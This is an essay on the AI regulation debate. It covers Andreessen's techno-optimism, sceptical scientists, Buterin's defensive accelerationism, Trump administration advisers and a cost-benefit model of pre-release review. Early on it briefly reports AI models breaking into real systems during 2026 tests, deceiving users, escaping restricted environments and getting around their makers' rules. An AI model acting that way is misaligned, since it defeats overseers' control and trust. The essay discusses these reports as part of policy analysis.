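Marc Andreessen gave these ideas a much larger audience. He co-founded the browser company Netscape and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI companies and would profit from lighter regulation. He said he wrote his first essay on the subject because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*).

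In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) begins with decades of social science linking human intelligence to better health, higher income, more creativity and many other benefits. He argues that AI will extend these gains to everyone by giving every child a tutor and every scientist a collaborator. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published four months later, Andreessen (2023) calls intelligence "the ultimate engine of progress" and cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create.

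AI may plausibly provide tutors and better medicine, and few safety-first writers dispute this. But the social science only partly supports Andreessen's case, because it mostly shows that intelligence benefits the people who have it. A fraudster's intelligence, for example, may harm his victims. In notes on Andreessen's essay, the critic Alan Jacobs objects that it lists what intelligence has built but omits weapons. The argument from Nordhaus's figure also leaves out harm, since developers may bear as small a share of the harm as they capture of the benefits.

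Andreessen next argues that AI cannot turn on anyone. "AI doesn't want, it doesn't have goals", he writes, because it is not alive. In his view, animals fight to survive because evolution shaped them to, while AI is mathematics and code that people own and control. He calls the fear that AI will cause human extinction a category error and asks what evidence would disprove it.

He is right that an AI system won't necessarily have a survival instinct, and that films are a poor guide. But a system can pursue a goal without wanting anything, as a chess program does when it plays to win. Developers train models to complete tasks, and a model that completes them reliably has to get around obstacles, which sometimes include rules its makers care about. The models that broke into real systems during tests in 2026 were doing exercises that people had set them. *Why AI may not save the world*, a reply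 by a writer who is otherwise very optimistic about AI, argues that nobody can yet rule out systems developing goals that their programmers did not choose.

The demand for a testable hypothesis is fair, and it is often answered poorly. Researchers can now test whether a model deceives its users or breaks out of a restricted environment, and sometimes it does. But they cannot test in advance whether such behaviour would ever lead to human extinction. That claim still depends on argument, and reasonable people disagree widely about how strong the argument is.

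The moral claim is the most extreme. The manifesto states that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls deaths "a form of murder" if they could have been prevented by AI that someone stopped from existing. If a cure arrives a year late, people do die who would have lived. But delay increases total deaths only if the extra speed would save more people than it kills. Suppose, for illustration, that a year's delay leads to a million deaths. It would still save lives on average if it cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people by more than 1 in 8,000. For a disaster that kills 10 million, it would have to cut the chance by more than 10 percentage points. The argument therefore depends on the size and likelihood of the danger, which Andreessen dismissed in the previous premise.

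The word "murder" makes the claim more inflammatory without supporting it. An investor who funds a photo app instead of medical research also delays a cure, but nobody accuses him of a crime.

Andreessen accepts one danger, that AI "will make it easier for bad people to do bad things". He proposes that governments enforce existing criminal law and work with companies to use AI for defence. He considers restrictions on AI itself hopeless, because the knowledge is freely available and only a world government that watched every computer could contain it. This argument is roughly true of small models, but training a frontier model takes huge data centres, which are few and easy to find. Cheaper training methods reduce this difference over time.

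The first essay compares campaigners and companies that want AI rules to the Baptists and bootleggers, who both gained from Prohibition for different reasons. The manifesto lists "trust and safety", "risk management" and the precautionary principle among the names of a "mass demoralization campaign". It says the principle was invented to stop civilian nuclear power, but historians usually trace it to West German environmental policy in the 1970s, where clean air was an early concern. The manifesto's "patron saints" include Verdon's and bayeslord's accounts and Nick Land, but while Land argues that the machine of technology and capital leaves humanity behind, Andreessen writes that it "works for us". Andreessen also calls his philosophy material rather than political, a claim Meyer (2023) rejects in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*.

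Andreessen's tone had become milder by 2026, but his view had changed little. In a May conversation, *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026), he described AI more as a layer of help for human thinking than as a replacement for people. A month later, in a discussion of the economy, *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), he blamed regulation, policy choices and infrastructure for many of the biggest barriers to progress. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.

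### Scientists who doubt the catastrophe

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks today's language models will not reach human-level intelligence because they lack a proper understanding of the physical world and cannot really plan. He has also argued in talks that they are prone to error because they produce answers one token at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, an answer of *n* tokens stays on course with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of 1 per cent and 500 tokens, that is about 0.7 per cent. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that builds a different kind of AI.

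The formula assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake. Current models run code, read the error messages and try again, and they complete tasks that take far more than 500 tokens. This is evidence against the strong form of the argument, though LeCun could still be right that other designs will work better. He also argues that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers can build AI systems whose objectives include safety limits. Someone who puts safety first can accept both points and still ask who checks that the engineers set those limits correctly.

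Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning team and the education company Coursera, in 2015 compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In early 2025 he wrote that safety is a property of applications, not of the underlying technology. An electric motor, for example, can go into a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, so it makes little sense to ask whether the motor itself is safe.

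The comparison works for most uses of AI, but less well when a model supplies expertise that an attacker lacks, or when the model chooses its own steps towards a goal. Governments also control some general-purpose materials, such as fertilisers that can be used to make explosives, because they cannot identify every bad user in advance.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, sets out the most complete sceptical position. They expect AI to be as important as electricity or the internet, and to spread about as slowly. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals and banks to be similarly slow to trust AI with important decisions, which would leave time to notice problems and fix them. They also think people can limit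 an AI system's power to affect the world even as its ability grows.

They especially doubt that models themselves can be made safe from misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish marketing from a scam, because the difference depends on facts outside the conversation. They prefer resilience, which means stopping attacks where they occur through email filters, secure software and screening by companies that make DNA to order, to "nonproliferation", which means limiting who has powerful models. If only a few companies have such models, society depends on those companies never failing.

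The obvious difficulty is that attackers and defenders adopt technology at different speeds. A hospital may take ten years to modernise its software, but a criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out. AI companies can also use their own models for research immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that attackers face practical obstacles too, since someone with instructions for a weapon still has to build it. How long these obstacles delay attackers probably differs between hacking, which is all digital, and biology, which requires laboratory work.

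They are not accelerationists, and their position is compatible with some of the rules that safety-first writers want. In late 2025, they and the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superhuman and may destroy humanity, published a statement of what they agreed on. Both sides supported transparency, auditing and reporting. They also agreed that AI would stop being a normal technology if systems that could do nearly everything people do arrived within a few years.

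### Vitalik Buterin's defensive accelerationism

People who call themselves accelerationists disagree most sharply over whether anyone should steer the development of technology. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, published *My techno-optimism* in November 2023 as a response to Andreessen's manifesto, according to Fortune (2023). Like Andreessen, he believes that delaying technology is very harmful, but he wants people to choose which technologies to speed up.

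Buterin (2025) calls his approach defensive accelerationism, or d/acc. In *d/acc*, he says the "d" also stands for decentralised, democratic and differential. He argues that people should favour inventions that help defence more than attack and don't concentrate power, such as vaccines that anyone can make, cleaner indoor air and software that is hard to hack. He thinks e/acc with decentralisation added is still unstable, because where attack is easier than defence, either people live with a constant risk of catastrophe or somebody offers them protection and then never gives up the power.

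On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Buterin described another way that pure acceleration could end in concentrated power. If every AI project grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between the leader's size and its rivals' stays the same. If a project's percentage growth rate rises as it gets bigger, the leader pulls away. Suppose each project's size *x* grows at the rate 0.1*x*² a year, and one project starts at 1.1 while its rival starts at 1. After nine years the leader's size is 110 and the rival's is 10, so a project that started 10 per cent larger is now 11 times as large. No real project could follow this curve for long, but the example is a problem for e/acc because its case for freedom relies on continued competition, which unrestrained growth might end.

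Safety-first critics thought d/acc was too slow. Some expected human-level AI in three years and superintelligence three years later, which would leave no time to rebuild the world's defences. Buterin found this the most compelling objection to his first essay, and in 2025 he said which rules he would accept.

Buterin had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required safety tests before release for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Many opponents said it threatened open-source AI, but Buterin disagreed because it covered only the largest models. He thought its real weakness was its focus on training cost, since the Chinese company DeepSeek had just trained a very good model for about $6 million. He also expected governments to exempt their own militaries from such rules, and he considered militaries the most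 likely source of an AI catastrophe.

Buterin prefers liability rules, and would extend them to the owners of equipment that an AI system hijacks, since this would push them to secure it. If he became convinced that liability was not enough, he would support the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would need three new digital signatures every week to keep working, one from each of three international bodies. The same signatures would unlock every chip, so nobody could secretly exempt some chips from a shutdown.

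This goes much further than a 90-day wait for a few companies. It would require chip makers everywhere to build in the lock, and governments that distrust each other to share the keys. Yet Buterin, who proposed it, calls himself an accelerationist and objects to centralised control as strongly as Verdon does. He sees a weekly signature as less intrusive than official supervision of each model, because developers would hardly notice it until an emergency.

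Verdon starts from the same fear of concentrated power and wants individuals to have more AI of their own. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) discusses his idea of a "Second Amendment for AI", named after the American right to bear arms. He and Buterin debated in March 2026 on a podcast from Andreessen's firm. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026) lists among their topics open-source software, the risk of concentrated power, and whether slowing AI down is realistic or even desirable. It describes the central question as whether anyone can steer acceleration. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, May 2026) discusses "sanctuary technology", Buterin's term for systems that keep people safe without taking away their freedom.

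## What do the Silicon Valley policy advisers hold?

The advisers who took innovation-first ideas into the White House argue mostly about institutions, and rarely from entropy or the will of the universe. Someone can accept that a model is dangerous and still expect an approval office to be slow and open to political pressure. The advisers also disagree with one another more than their critics tend to assume. Dean Ball, who drafted much of the government's 2025 AI strategy, accepts a kind of legal duty that David Sacks, the best known of the group, has attacked.

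### Careers and offices

David Sacks was an early executive at PayPal and founded Yammer, a workplace messaging service that Microsoft bought for $1.2 billion in 2012. He later co-founded the investment firm Craft Ventures and became a host of *All-In*, a podcast popular with investors. In December 2024 Trump named him White House AI and crypto czar, an informal title for an adviser who coordinates policy across agencies. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks held the post until March 2026. He now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which has no authority over companies.

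In August 2025 Sacks wrote on X that predictions that one company would race ahead of the others had been wrong, because the leading models were close together and kept overtaking one another. He saw this competition as a safeguard. That October he warned that a "patchwork" of state laws would stifle innovation (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). The hacking incidents of 2026 seem to have barely changed his view. That September he put the responsibility for safety on developers and said of public fears, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, 2026, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

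Sriram Krishnan worked at Microsoft, Facebook and Twitter before becoming a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's investment firm. Trump made him senior White House policy adviser on AI in late 2024, which caused a dispute over his support for skilled immigration (Brady, *Senior AI Advisor to Leave Trump Administration*, 2026). Krishnan helped write the AI Action Plan of July 2025 and a later national policy framework, according to ANI's *White House AI Adviser Krishnan to Step Down* (2026). He left at the end of June 2026 without giving a reason, though he wrote that he wanted to help "tackle some of the large challenges facing America" on AI (South China Morning Post, *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position*, 2026).

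Krishnan was known for a hands-off approach, but his conduct in office shifted more than Sacks's did. In October 2025 he attacked what he called an "AI safety industrial complex" and accused safety groups of using California to "sneak in" laws for the whole country. The following May, in his last months in office, he helped arrange for Google, Microsoft and xAI to give the government access to their models before release, with 30 days for review, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*. The Action Plan had already called for government evaluation of frontier models, so this was not quite a reversal.

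Michael Kratsios, the council's other co-chair, worked for the investor Peter Thiel before joining the first Trump administration in 2017, and became the government's chief technology officer in 2019. In that period the White House issued guidance telling agencies to avoid rules that would needlessly hold back AI. Kratsios spent most of the Biden years at Scale AI, which supplies training data, and in March 2025 the Senate confirmed him as director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. That September he told the United Nations that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. His distrust of a central regulator therefore predates ChatGPT and does not depend on how any recent model performed.

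Dean Ball came from policy research and writes the newsletter *Hyperdimensional*. He was a senior adviser in Kratsios's office from April to August 2025, while the administration wrote the Action Plan. He then joined the Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank that complained in 2026 of a de facto licensing regime. Ball opposed SB 1047, California's vetoed testing bill, in 2024 but praised much of SB 53 a year later, largely because SB 1047 would have regulated how companies built and tested models, while SB 53 mainly requires them to disclose what they do.

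Andreessen Horowitz's policy staff includes Collin McCune, who runs government affairs, and Matt Perault, a former Facebook policy director who became head of AI policy in 2024. They want the law to punish harmful uses of AI and not to regulate the development of models. The firm has an obvious financial interest in this position. It is also well connected, and Andreessen himself advises Trump on science and technology.

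### "A DMV for AI"

Sacks made his best-known objection in August 2026, after Amodei defended his regulatory proposals in a long post on X. Sacks replied with a nine-point post on August 17, according to *分散还是集中？* (高, 2026), a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. He called the kind of agency Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI". A DMV, or department of motor vehicles, is the state office where Americans register cars and get driving licences, and many people associate it with long waits. Sacks predicted "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and a handicap against China, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* (Kahn, 2026).

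According to 高's account, Sacks meant this to cover almost any system of review. Amodei had compared AI regulation with aviation regulation and had also welcomed the idea of a body like FINRA, which American brokerage firms fund and a federal agency oversees. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a version of FINRA for AI. Sacks expected all of these designs to lead to queues.

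Some simple mathematics supports him up to a point. If submissions arrive at random and testing times vary, a basic model of a queue with one testing team gives

average time to a result = 1 / (capacity − submissions),

with capacity and submissions both counted per year. A team that needs about five weeks for each model can test ten a year. If developers submit five a year, they wait about ten weeks on average for a result. If they submit nine, they wait a year, although each test still takes only five weeks. So an agency can look adequately staffed and still cause serious delays.

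More testing capacity would shorten these delays. By the same formula, an agency that could test 20 models a year and received nine would return each one in about 33 days on average. A law can also set a deadline for the tests, as OpenAI's blueprint does. Sacks's prediction is therefore a strong objection to a small office whose approval every developer must wait for, but a much weaker one to a well-funded tester with a deadline and no veto.

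The comparison with cars also supports Sacks less than it seems to. A DMV licenses drivers and registers individual vehicles, but it does not approve new car designs. The Environmental Protection Agency must certify a new model's emissions before sale. For safety, though, manufacturers certify that their own designs meet federal standards, and regulators can test the cars later and order recalls. An AI law modeled on the car safety system would set binding standards without making developers wait for approval.

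Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, answers Sacks by pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, so regulation has plainly not ended competition there. The example is fair but limited, because inspectors check a restaurant's kitchen and don't have to approve each new dish before it is served. An AI regulator could similarly examine a company's safety practices from time to time and let it release models in between. Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed something close to this in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They suggested regulating large AI developers as organisations, with spending on AI research as one possible trigger, instead of setting rules for each model above a compute threshold.

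### "Too powerful to centralize"

Sacks also made a broader argument about power in his post. He wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize". The more AI can do, the more anyone gains by controlling who may use it. An official who can block a release has some of that control and may use it to help friends or punish opponents.

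A veto over release can also concentrate power in the developer. If the government keeps a model from the public but lets the developer keep using it internally, only the developer has the new ability. Amodei's November plan partly deals with this by restricting internal use too. The voluntary scheme of 2026 does less, because the developer and officials together choose which "trusted partners" get a covered model first. Sacks worries about a small group deciding who gets access, and the policy of the administration he advises largely fits that description.

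Amodei calls the choice between concentration and free distribution false. In 高's account, he argues that fair procedures tie power to rules instead of individuals, and he compares them with courts, which can be rigid but protect the weak better than mob justice. He also thinks AI concentrates power with or without regulation, because training and running the best models takes so much computing power. Publishing the weights would shift the advantage to whoever owns the most chips.

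Even without any review, companies that keep their weights private decide who can use their models, at what price and for what. Only open-weight models fully distribute AI, and even then users need hardware to run them. Someone who took Sacks's slogan literally would therefore have to object to closed models as well as to regulators.

Distribution also works badly when a single bad user can do enormous harm. Suppose each person with access to a model has an independent one-in-a-million chance of using it to cause a disaster. The chance that at least one does so is about 0.01 per cent with 100 users and about 63 per cent with a million. Wide access may still be safer if the same users build defences, as they often can against hacking. That case is harder to make for engineered diseases, because a pathogen can spread before anyone has a vaccine.

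Sacks's most persuasive argument is about official discretion. If officials can block models without having to publish their reasons, they can abuse that power, whatever their original motives. This is not an argument against requiring developers to submit models to tests and publish the results, because that requirement spreads knowledge about a model without restricting who can use it.

### "There will not be an FDA for AI"

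Krishnan rejected licensing in an interview that the Financial Times published on July 3, 2026, as he was leaving government. "There will not be an FDA for AI," he said, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). A company can't sell a new medicine until it has shown the Food and Drug Administration that the drug is safe and works, and the agency has approved it. Krishnan argued that a central agency would slow AI down because developers would need "a team of lawyers" to release anything. He also said that the government was not in the business of picking winners and losers.

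His comparison is narrower than Sacks's. It rules out a system in which developers must wait for permission, so it conflicts with Amodei's plans and probably with the veto in the Senate talks. It is compatible with the voluntary reviews that Krishnan had helped to arrange, and even with a compulsory test that couldn't block a release, though nothing he said suggests that he wanted one.

The timing was awkward because the government had held back models from Anthropic and OpenAI only weeks earlier. The two companies had no published standard to meet and no timetable, whereas a drug maker knows what kind of evidence the FDA wants and has a target date for the decision.

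*Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Politico report that some of Krishnan's natural allies, AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation, were calling the president's ad hoc crackdown worse than anything President Biden had proposed. They had opposed a licensing office partly because it might act slowly and unpredictably, and now they faced unpredictable government action without one. Krishnan kept his promise about the form of regulation, but a developer deciding when to launch cares at least as much about whether officials will intervene.

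### Where the advisers differ

The AI Action Plan is the best guide to the views the advisers share. Kratsios, Sacks and Secretary of State Marco Rubio signed its introduction, and Krishnan and Ball worked on the text. It encouraged open-weight models and directed CAISI to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks. It also directed agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary federal funding. In March 2026 the White House went further in legislative recommendations to Congress. It advised against creating any new federal body to write AI rules and asked Congress to override state laws on AI development.

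| | Licensing | Voluntary review | Transparency duties | Open-weight models | Federal preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks | Against | Wary | Opposes a patchwork of state duties | For | For |
| Krishnan | Against | Helped to arrange it | Attacked the use of California law to set national rules | For | For |
| Kratsios | Against | Signed a plan that supports it | Prefers existing agencies and industry standards | For | For |
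| Ball | Against | For | Accepts them for the largest developers | For | For, with federal duties in return |
| Andreessen Horowitz staff | Against | Accept federal work to measure security risks | Accept a short federal disclosure | For | For, with states free to police harmful uses |

Everyone in the table rejects licensing and supports open-weight models and some form of preemption, meaning federal law would displace state law. They disagree about what the government should know before a release and what companies should have to tell the public.

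The administration was split on voluntary review. According to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, worked behind the scenes to encourage some oversight. Curi puts Sacks on the other side with Emil Michael, a former Uber executive who oversees research at the Pentagon. Both are wary of a slowdown and of new rules that might reduce competition. Sacks also questioned the independence of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. If he is right that evaluators are too close to some developers, there should be better safeguards on who does the testing. A government tester would be one possible answer, but Sacks does not want one with the power to approve models.

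Transparency separates Ball from Sacks most clearly. In October 2024 Ball wrote an article for Time with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who later led the *AI 2027* scenario. They disagreed about how dangerous AI was likely to be, but they agreed that leading developers should:

- disclose major new capabilities, including those of models they had not yet released
- publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow
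- publish their reasoning about the risks and how they will control them
- protect employees who report dangers

Ball's reasoning is consistent with an innovation-first view. If nobody outside the companies knows what the models can do, the public and Congress will either ignore a real danger or overreact to an imagined one. A disclosure rule reduces both risks without requiring officials to predict the future.

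In 2025 he worked this into a proposal for federal law. Congress would override certain kinds of state AI law for three years, and in return the largest developers would be legally required to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and the principles their models follow. Sacks, by contrast, has argued for preemption chiefly as relief from state rules. In September 2026 he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own if they wished and to stop asking for an approval process that would displace product liability.

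Sacks says that critics like him have never opposed all regulation. 高 reports this as one of his replies to Amodei, whom he accused of attacking a straw man. But Sacks has been much more specific about the rules he rejects than about any he would support for frontier models, so it is hard to tell how much he and Ball would disagree if Congress offered them a single federal disclosure law with no testing requirement, which they might both accept.

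Ball has also proposed private regulation, in which the government would authorise independent bodies to set safety standards and certify developers. Developers could decline certification and still release their models, but those that joined would get some protection from lawsuits. The independent bodies look much like the authorised private testers in Amodei's June framework, but Amodei would make the tests compulsory and let the government block a model that failed. The weakness of Ball's plan is that the most reckless company has the least reason to join, unless the legal protection is valuable enough to attract it.

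The Andreessen Horowitz staff are between Ball and Sacks on this question. Perault has proposed a "model facts" label, similar to a nutrition label, with basic information such as the model's developer, the period its training data covers and its intended uses. The label would be cheap for a small company to produce, but outsiders would learn almost nothing from it about whether a model can help with a cyberattack, which Ball's version is meant to reveal.

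### Who advises the White House now

By December 2026 someone from outside Silicon Valley had taken over the formal lead on AI. Trump had ruled out Bessent as the new czar, and the search seemed to have stalled in late September, according to *Trump plans for AI czar languish ahead of CEO meeting* (Gold, 2026). Days later Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" (*Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, Fortune, 2026). Clayton is a corporate lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members.

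The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's responsibility, according to Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026), which relays reporting from The Wall Street Journal. The report is therefore due around the end of January 2027. Clayton said the aims are to stay ahead in superintelligence and to put the interests of the American people first. These aims don't commit him to either side of the argument about testing.

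Silicon Valley is still represented in the group by its co-chair, Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office and was formerly a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Kupor told Curi that a fixed law could soon be out of date and have unintended consequences. He suggested that different agencies might each regulate part of AI. He and other officials also have considerable faith in outside audits and direct reports to company boards, which they think have securities-law consequences serious enough to rival government oversight.

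This argument has some merit, because directors who have read an alarming audit cannot easily tell investors that all is well. But securities law protects people who buy shares, and most of the people a model might harm are not shareholders. A company could tell its investors honestly about a risk to the public and then take that risk.

The staff around the group changed again in November, when Stephen Miller was to replace Wiles as chief of staff. Trump announced that the change would take effect on November 9, days after Republicans lost control of Congress (Whisnant, 2026, *Stephen Miller takes over Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles*). The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* describes Wiles as the undisputed coordinator of AI policy for the previous eight months, a period that began around the time Sacks stepped down as czar. Her departure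 removed one of the two senior officials whom Curi had identified as supporters of voluntary review.

The testing body that supporters of voluntary review depend on is in a weak position. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the administration recently asked its officials to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that the center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Its closeness to the White House makes Sacks's warning about centralised power more plausible, because a tester under political direction could be lenient with a friendly company and strict with a hostile one.

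### Reactions in Silicon Valley

*AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026), an Associated Press story run by KQED, reports that founders and investors at San Francisco's Tech Week in October were "ebullient" about the White House's reluctance to regulate. ABC News' fuller copy, *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026), describes a crowded event where founders and funders said the hands-off approach would mean higher profits for companies building AI for defence and security. One of the meetings was part of a series of events organised by Andreessen Horowitz.

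This is good evidence of the mood among people raising and investing money that week, but weaker evidence of the mood across the industry, since someone who wanted stricter rules had little reason to attend. Much of the enthusiasm was also about government spending. One speaker told the audience that $13.5 billion of a $1 trillion defence budget would go to autonomous systems and AI, and an investor can welcome that money without having any view on safety tests.

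David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, gave the Associated Press a different view. Trump had just persuaded AI companies to sign a 308-word voluntary agreement to follow safety protocols and set up internal monitoring teams. "This is no substitute for hard law," Robinson said. He noted that new generations of models now arrive within weeks of each other. If he is right about the dangers, that pace makes unsupervised releases riskier, but it would also add more models to the queue that Sacks predicts.

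Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn and was an executive at PayPal with Sacks, publicly disagreed with him in October 2025. Sacks had accused Anthropic of seeking rules that would hurt its competitors, and Hoffman replied that the company was "one of the good guys". He acknowledged that his firm, Greylock, has invested in Anthropic. He also praised Microsoft, Google and OpenAI for trying to release AI safely, and criticised unnamed laboratories that he said disregarded the effects on society.

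Hoffman disagrees with Sacks mainly about which companies deserve trust, and his defence of Anthropic did not include a call for licensing. In *Superagency* (2025), written with Greg Beato, he argues for releasing AI to the public early and improving it through use, which is close to Thierer's case for permissionless innovation. Elon Musk's position is less clear. He supported SB 1047 in 2024, when most of the industry opposed it, but a year later he backed Sacks against Hoffman in a one-word post.

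## Does review before release delay benefits, and what does the delay cost?

Krishnan's objection to an "FDA for AI" continues an argument that economists and doctors have had about the real FDA since the 1960s. Officials may have to explain to a congressional committee why they approved a harmful product, but they rarely have to explain why they held back a good one for a year, because, as Wildavsky pointed out, nobody knows whom it would have helped. Officials who want to avoid blame will therefore ask for another study, even when approval would probably do more good than harm.

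### Why regulators lean towards delay

Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, told Congress that over the previous ten years there had been too many hearings criticising approvals to count. He could not find a single hearing in the agency's history about its failure to approve a drug. Seidman (1977), in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, gives an example of the delay that can result. The FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972. Staff told Seidman that one reviewer with the power to block heart drugs distrusted manufacturers and thought doctors already had enough drugs. A colleague said both attitudes were sound but that the reviewer carried them to extremes.

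Regulators also face pressure to be lenient. Ralph Nader, the consumer campaigner, told senators that drug companies pushed the FDA a thousand times harder than consumer groups did. A government inquiry later found that FDA managers had used improper and sometimes unlawful methods to sideline reviewers hostile to the industry. Seidman also points out that the preference for visible victims can produce too little protection. Governments spend almost without limit to rescue a trapped miner, but much less per life on making mines safer.

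The people who lose from a delay are easier to identify with AI than with drugs. When the government suspended Anthropic's models for 18 days in 2026, the company and its customers knew what they had lost. Patients who might have benefited from a discovery made with the models still can't be identified, but neither can the victims of a fraud or cyberattack that nobody traces back to a model. The bias towards delay is therefore probably weaker for routine AI releases than for drugs in 1970, though it could become as strong after a well-publicised disaster.

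### Updates, and projects that nobody starts

Review can delay a release by more than the days a test takes, because models may wait in a queue if the agency is near capacity. AI models may also need review more often than drugs, since a drug company sells the same molecule for decades while an AI developer may change its model every few weeks. Suppose every new version needs a 30-day review. If the developer can work on the next version in the meantime, users get each version a month late, but the delay does not grow. If the developer has to see how people use one version before it can finish the next, the delays add up. A company that would have released four versions a year, one every 90 days, would then release three.

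Some updates fix security holes, and reviewing them before release would leave users exposed for longer. A law could exempt minor changes and urgent fixes, but developers would then have a reason to describe large changes as minor.

The least visible harm from delay is that some projects never begin. For example, a model might cost $100 million to build and earn $10 million a month for a year, until something better replaced it, for a profit of $20 million. If a 90-day review took away three of those months, the model would earn only $90 million, and investors wouldn't fund it. The public would then never get the model, instead of getting it three months late. This assumes that the review doesn't delay the replacement too. If it does, the first model may still get its full year.

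### When does a review pay for itself?

A review is worth its delay if

*q* × *r* × *H* > *b* × *d*,

where *q* is the chance that a model has a serious defect, *r* is the chance that the review catches it, *H* is the harm avoided, *b* is the benefit the model would bring each day and *d* is the number of days lost.

Suppose a hypothetical model would bring the public $100 million of benefits a day but might have a defect that would do $1 trillion of damage. A review would have a 50 per cent chance of catching the defect. A 30-day review would cost $3 billion in lost benefits, so it would be worthwhile if *q*, the probability that the model has the defect, is above $3 billion ÷ (0.5 × $1 trillion), or 0.6 per cent. A 90-day review would cost $9 billion, so *q* would have to be above 1.8 per cent. Officials faced a similar choice over the 2026 executive order, which cut the review period from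 90 days to 30.

The result depends heavily on the size of the harm.

| Harm avoided | Chance of a defect needed to justify 30 days | Chance needed to justify 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 60% | Never worth it |
| $100 billion | 6% | 18% |
| $1 trillion | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| $100 trillion | 0.006% | 0.018% |

Even if they agree on every other number, someone who expects AI to cause bad but limited cyberattacks will therefore find a three-month review absurd, while someone who expects engineered pandemics will consider the delay small compared with the harm it could prevent. Nobody has a good estimate of *q* for frontier models either, so a precise answer from this formula deserves little trust.

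Three of the quantities are easy to misread. The chance *q* should cover only defects that remain after the developer's own tests, since a review adds nothing by finding what the company would have found and fixed anyway. For *r*, a defect should count as caught only if someone acts on it. And *b* should be the new model's improvement over models that people can already use. Customers still have those models during a review, so the loss may be a small fraction of what the new one is worth.

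False alarms, however, weaken the case for review. If the review wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe models and each loses another 180 days, the expected cost of a 30-day review rises by about $1.8 billion, and the required *q* rises from 0.6 to about 0.96 per cent. When defects are rare, most alarms are false. If 1 per cent of 1,000 models were defective, the review would correctly flag 5 and wrongly flag 99. Two more weeks of testing after a flag would be tolerable, but an indefinite ban could cost more than the review itself.

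Delay only postpones some benefits. A company that has to wait a month for a new model to rewrite its accounting software still gets the software. If $3 billion of such work happens 30 days later, the loss at 5 per cent annual interest is about $12 million, and the required *q* falls to 0.0025 per cent. But a patient who dies during the wait gets nothing from a later cure. Real delays cause both kinds of loss, and advocates on each side tend to pick the examples that suit them.

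The calculation also changes if people can stop the harm partway. If the developer of a closed model would withdraw it after a tenth of the damage, a review avoids $100 billion of harm instead of $1 trillion, and a 30-day wait is worthwhile only if the chance of a defect is at least 6 per cent. The full trillion still applies to an open-weight model, because the developer can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. The same review can therefore be worthwhile for an open-weight model but not for a closed one. If the harm is human extinction, putting a dollar figure on it makes little sense, because nobody would be left to enjoy the gains from earlier release.

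### What happened when America tightened drug approval

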